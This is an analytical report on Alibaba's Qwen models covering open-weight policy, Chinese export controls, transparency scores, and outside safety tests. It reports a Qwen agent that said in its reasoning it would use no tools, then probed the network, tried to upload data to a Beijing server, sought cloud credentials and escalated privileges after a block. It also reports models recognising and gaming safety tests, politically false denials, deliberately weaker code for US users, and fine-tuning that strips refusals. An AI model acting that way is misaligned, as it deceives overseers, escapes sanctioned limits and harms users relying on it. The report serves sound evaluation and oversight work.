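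Alibaba promised smaller open versions of Qwen4 when it launched Qwen4-Max, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The first arrived less than three weeks later. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model has 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time, and that people can run it on their own machines. The released weights support image and video input, which Alibaba left out of the open Qwen3.8-Max.

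### The 2026 export controls

In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping called for more open source. Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed because Xi had also called for security and control in the same speech. The talks did not stop Alibaba from releasing the weights of a flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August.

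On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Public consultation ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster cited in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

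These controls would apply to models rather than services, the reverse of the Interim Measures. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app, but the rules would cover sending the model itself abroad or running it on servers there. Open-source releases would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt.

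Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters. The exemption should cover the published weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba would probably have had to register Qwen4-Max before releasing its weights, because the model is over the size threshold and Alibaba has not published it. Registration may not have been much of an obstacle, since DeepSeek and MiniMax completed theirs within a week of the proposal. It is not known whether Alibaba has applied to register any Qwen model.

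### Alibaba's reasons for opening and closing models

Alibaba says it publishes weights to lower technical and cost barriers and to let people adapt the models to their own languages and needs. It also argues that a worldwide community of users makes the models stronger and encourages responsible practice. Of these reasons, only encouraging responsible practice has much to do with safety.

Openness also has commercial benefits that Alibaba puts less weight on. Developers who get used to Qwen may later pay for Alibaba's larger models or rent its computers. Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that by August 2026 Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, far more than Google's or Meta's open models.

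No public explanation is known for why Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. A commercial motive is plausible, because other companies can host an open model and compete with Alibaba on price. Keeping the weights closed reserves that business for Alibaba, which charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than it charged for Qwen3.8-Max.

Safety may also have influenced the decision to keep the weights closed. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that Alibaba added protections amid concern about the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models. That explains the extra safety training but doesn't explain why the weights stayed closed. The export controls are a third possible reason, but nobody at Alibaba is known to have cited them either. In December DeepSeek set safety conditions for releasing its most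 capable weights. Alibaba is not known to have published similar conditions, so outsiders can't predict whether it will release the weights of its next flagship model.

### Safeguards after download

Released weights keep the effects of safety alignment and of removing dangerous material from the training data, because both affect the model's parameters. The licence also applies to anyone who downloads the model.

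Most other safeguards, such as account suspensions and filters on prompts and answers, apply only to models that Alibaba hosts. Alibaba can also correct a hosted model for all its users at once. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can add Qwen3Guard or YuFeng-XGuard, which are both free to download, but can also leave them out.

Users can also weaken the safeguards inside the weights. Further training on a modest number of examples can teach a model to stop refusing. AAIG used models without their safety training to generate data for XGuard. Filtering the training data is probably harder to undo, since the user has to teach the model something it never learned, but a determined group with attack data could try.

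### The case for and against open weights

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards fail, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. With a hosted model, they depend on Alibaba's permission and may find that the model has changed. This access is especially valuable for Qwen because Alibaba publishes so few safety results for its flagship models.

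Users also benefit from open models, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to Alibaba, and a university can adapt one to a language that few companies serve. Smaller models bring most of these benefits, since few organisations can afford to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

The main argument against releasing weights is that a release is permanent. If someone found a dangerous ability in Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba could restrict it on its own servers the same day, but could not reach the copies on other people's machines. It also could not correct the models that others had built from Qwen, which numbered more than 300,000 by August 2026, according to Zhang. Malicious users also have the most reason to remove the safeguards and ignore the licence.

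How much risk a release adds depends on what is already available. On one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, according to Stan. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed therefore probably does little to limit attackers, who can get similar capabilities elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if all of them act on it, the best open model will keep improving without anyone having judged that it is safe to release.

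## What outside tests and audits found

Alibaba scores badly in outside assessments of how much it publishes about the safety of its models. Outside evidence on how the models behave is more limited, and much of it comes from companies that sell either a rival model or a fix for the fault they report.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item disclosed. Alibaba first appeared in the December 2025 edition, with a score of 26. The average fell from 58 to 40 that year, according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index* reports that DeepSeek, which also releases its weights, scored 32 and that IBM came first with 95.

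Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reviewed Alibaba's Qwen3. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and Stanford's researchers wrote the reports on the other six, including Alibaba and Anthropic. For the safety indicators, the researchers searched Qwen3's technical report and its Hugging Face and GitHub pages, so they could have missed something Alibaba published elsewhere.

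The table groups some of the indicators by subject.

| Subject | Indicators | Alibaba's points |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered, risk tests and outside testers | 5 | 0 |
| Safety measures and evidence that they work | 4 | 0 |
| Theft prevention, release stages and risk thresholds | 3 | 0 |
| Bug bounty, reporting of flaws, protection for researchers, incidents | 5 | 0 |
| Capabilities and capability tests | 4 | 2 |
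| Version policy, change log and plans for future models | 3 | 3 |

Alibaba scored zero on all 17 safety indicators in the first four rows. When it released Qwen3, it published detailed results for mathematics, coding and other abilities, and could have included safety results there but didn't. It also became less open about how much of the test material appeared in the training data. It disclosed a figure for Qwen2, but Stanford CRFM found none for Qwen3.

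A zero in this index means that a company has disclosed too little, not necessarily that it has done nothing. On 11 of the 17 safety indicators, a developer can earn the point by stating that it lacks the measure in question. A company that says it has no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) scores the same as one that describes its bounty in full. Alibaba could have raised its total considerably just by stating which measures it lacked.

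Some of the zeros matter less than others. Theft prevention matters little for a model that anyone can download. The Qwen team published safety rates for one small Qwen3 model in its Qwen3Guard report, but five months after releasing the model, and the index's standard is publication at release. The lack of a procedure for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, since Alibaba offers its models for anyone to run. At the time of the review, it had not told people where to report a dangerous fault or promised not to sue researchers who looked for one in good faith.

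### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It covered 857 models that they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the main figures from Reuters:

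- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model.
- Nine (1.1%) had one by the time of launch.
- 813 had no safety disclosure at all.

The remaining 13 presumably had some statement about safety but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. The launch figure matters most for open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them after release.

These totals limit how well Alibaba can have done, though they do not show how it compares with the other eight companies. Alibaba Cloud counts more than 325 open Qwen models, so even if all 31 results were Alibaba's, they would cover fewer than one in ten. Counting releases is crude, since it gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship. But Alibaba would not do much better if only its recent flagships were counted, because it launched Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report and no safety results for Qwen4-Max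 are known.

The companies may have run tests that they did not publish. Alibaba almost certainly did, because a provider must submit a safety assessment to complete the filing for a public chatbot in China. That assessment mostly covers whether answers comply with Chinese content rules, so it may reveal little about risks such as help with cyberattacks.

### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight preview of the Qwen4 design, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. Alibaba released the model on 24 August, and it had more than three million downloads on Hugging Face by late October (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*).

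Cohere gave the model a task from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents (models that can run commands on a computer as well as write text) on security analysts' work. The model had to write a rule to detect malware that someone downloads into a temporary folder and then runs.

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no connection to the outside.

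Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. A supervisor relying on that reasoning would have expected no commands, and would have caught the upload only by watching the commands the model ran.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere calculates that a service with 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such calls. This estimate is rough because the behaviour is so rare. If Cohere saw the upload only once, the 95% confidence interval would run from about a fortieth of the measured rate to more than five times it.

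Cohere then tried to find the trigger by having the model complete the beginning of its own command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model targeted 169.254.169.254, an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to obtain credentials, though there were no live keys to find.

When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share that named a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common such host was an Alibaba file proxy.

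These percentages measure how the model finishes a suspicious command that someone else has started, not how often it starts one. Some of the results are unsurprising. A command to save a download needs an address to download from, and the key-fetching address is common in ordinary cloud software, so other coding models might well produce it too. Without the same figures for other models, it is hard to tell how unusual Qwen is. The Alibaba proxy is better evidence that Qwen is unusual, since a model with no exposure to Alibaba's systems would be unlikely to name it.

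In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a RAM disk (temporary storage in a computer's memory) but lacked the necessary rights. When the system blocked the attempt, the model used a Linux trick to gain administrator rights inside the test environment.

Cohere could not determine whether the upload was deliberate or a leftover from training. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) gives the example of leftover data that Alibaba had failed to remove from the model's training environments. Researchers TechCrunch consulted thought a leftover was more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

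The details support them. The model tried to send a short placeholder rather than anything of value, which looks more like a routine connection test. Alibaba may well train its agents on machines that store their results in Alibaba Cloud, and a model could learn such commands there. Acting less than once in 100,000 calls, and then sending only a placeholder, would also be a poor way to spy. But none of this rules out intent, and the risk to the person running the model is much the same either way, because a command left over from training could just as easily upload a real file.

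Cohere has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with Qwen, selling its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign" alternative. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* sets out to refute the belief that data cannot leave a company that runs open weights on its own servers. The test shows that data can leave if the servers can reach the internet, but that would be true of an agent built on any model. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst went further than the published results, which concern one model, when he warned that Qwen models in general "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting".

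Alibaba had not commented by 27 October. Cornelißen reports that the company did not answer questions from VentureBeat and The Register, and no later reply is known. An explanation would be valuable because only Alibaba can check whether the Beijing bucket belonged to its own training system.

Other researchers can check much of the rest because Cohere tested a model that anyone can download. Reproducing the upload might take hundreds of thousands of calls, but the command-completion test needs only a few hundred and would be easy to run on rival models too. No independent replication is known.

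### Recognising a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no such ability to nearly the level of US models within a few months. For example, the reasoning produced by DeepSeek's V4 Pro described the scenario it was given as probably fictional.

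There is no known figure for Qwen, so we can't assume that its models do the same. If they do, good results in safety tests are weaker evidence that the models are safe, but bad results are still worrying because a model that knows it is being tested has, if anything, a reason to behave well. Testers can partly allow for this by checking the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though Cohere's case shows that the reasoning does not always match what the model does next.

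### Political answers

Preventing harm and censoring politics are different aims, even if a developer uses the same kind of training for both. Refusing to explain how to make a bomb may protect someone from injury, while avoiding a question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square protects a government from embarrassment. A model can be good at preventing harm and still censor political answers, so a high score on an ordinary safety test is no evidence that it answers political questions honestly.

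Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, tested a Qwen model on politically sensitive questions in October 2026. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that the model denied that there are forced-labour camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and deflected questions about Tiananmen. Nearly nine in ten of its answers showed censorship, political bias or framing in line with propaganda.

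That figure combines several different faults. A user who gets a refusal knows the question went unanswered, but a confident false denial can mislead someone who knows nothing about the subject. The Qwen team's definition of politically sensitive content covers falsehoods about government actions, which, taken literally, would include such a denial. Chinese approval rules may favour slanted answers over refusals, because they limit how often a chatbot may refuse questions it ought to answer.

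The nine-in-ten figure also reflects Hirundo's choice of sensitive subjects, so it is not the rate for political questions generally, let alone for everyday use. Judging how much of the slant is particular to Qwen would require other models' results on the same questions.

Mills applies the finding to "uncensored" versions of Qwen, which outside developers make by reducing or removing the model's safety training. Some people prefer these versions for agents because the models carry out long instructions without refusing or adding warnings. Mills argues that removing the safety training exposes the political bias already in a model's weights rather than making the model neutral.

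This is plausible, because training a model not to refuse does not teach it facts missing from its data or correct false claims it learned. But Mills does not name the model behind the political figure, and the only Qwen model named in the article is an official release. The finding is therefore weak evidence about altered versions. A proper test would put the same questions to an official model and an uncensored copy of it, and count refusals separately from false or slanted answers.

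It is equally unclear how far the result applies to Alibaba's own chatbot, since filters could make the chatbot more restrictive than the weights alone. A slant in the weights matters most when users may not know they are relying on a Qwen model, for example in software that summarises or translates documents.

### Security of generated code

Hirundo also tested Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an official Qwen model for writing software, by changing how the system prompt described the user. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The model was 19% more likely to write vulnerable code when the prompt described the user as a "US defense contractor" than as a "Chinese defense contractor".

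If this finding holds up, the fault is serious, because someone who checked the model's code under a neutral prompt would not find it. But the 19% is a relative figure, so the absolute difference could be small or large. If 5% of the programs for the Chinese contractor were vulnerable, about 6% of those for the American one would be. If the first figure were 50%, the second would be nearly 60%. The published account gives neither rate, nor the number of programs Hirundo tested.

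Detecting a small difference between the contractors takes many programs. Suppose that 20% of the programs for the Chinese contractor were vulnerable and 23.8% of those for the American one. A researcher would need roughly 1,850 programs for each contractor to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 for each, chance alone could easily produce the same gap.

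Hirundo attributes the gap to the model's weights, not just to the difference in the prompts. The weights must play some part, since they determine how the model responds to any prompt, but that does not show that anyone at Alibaba intended the effect. A model could pick up associations between countries and kinds of code from its training data without anyone noticing. Describing the user as a French or Brazilian contractor, or not mentioning a contractor, would show whether the model treats Americans differently or only reacts to changes in wording. Running the same test on a model from outside China would show whether the problem is specific to Qwen.

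Hirundo says it can correct the fault with a method it calls "behavioral unlearning", so it gains if customers believe the official model is unsafe. No independent replication of either finding is known. The coding test is easier to repeat, because the model's name is public and automated tools can check much of the code it writes for known types of flaws.
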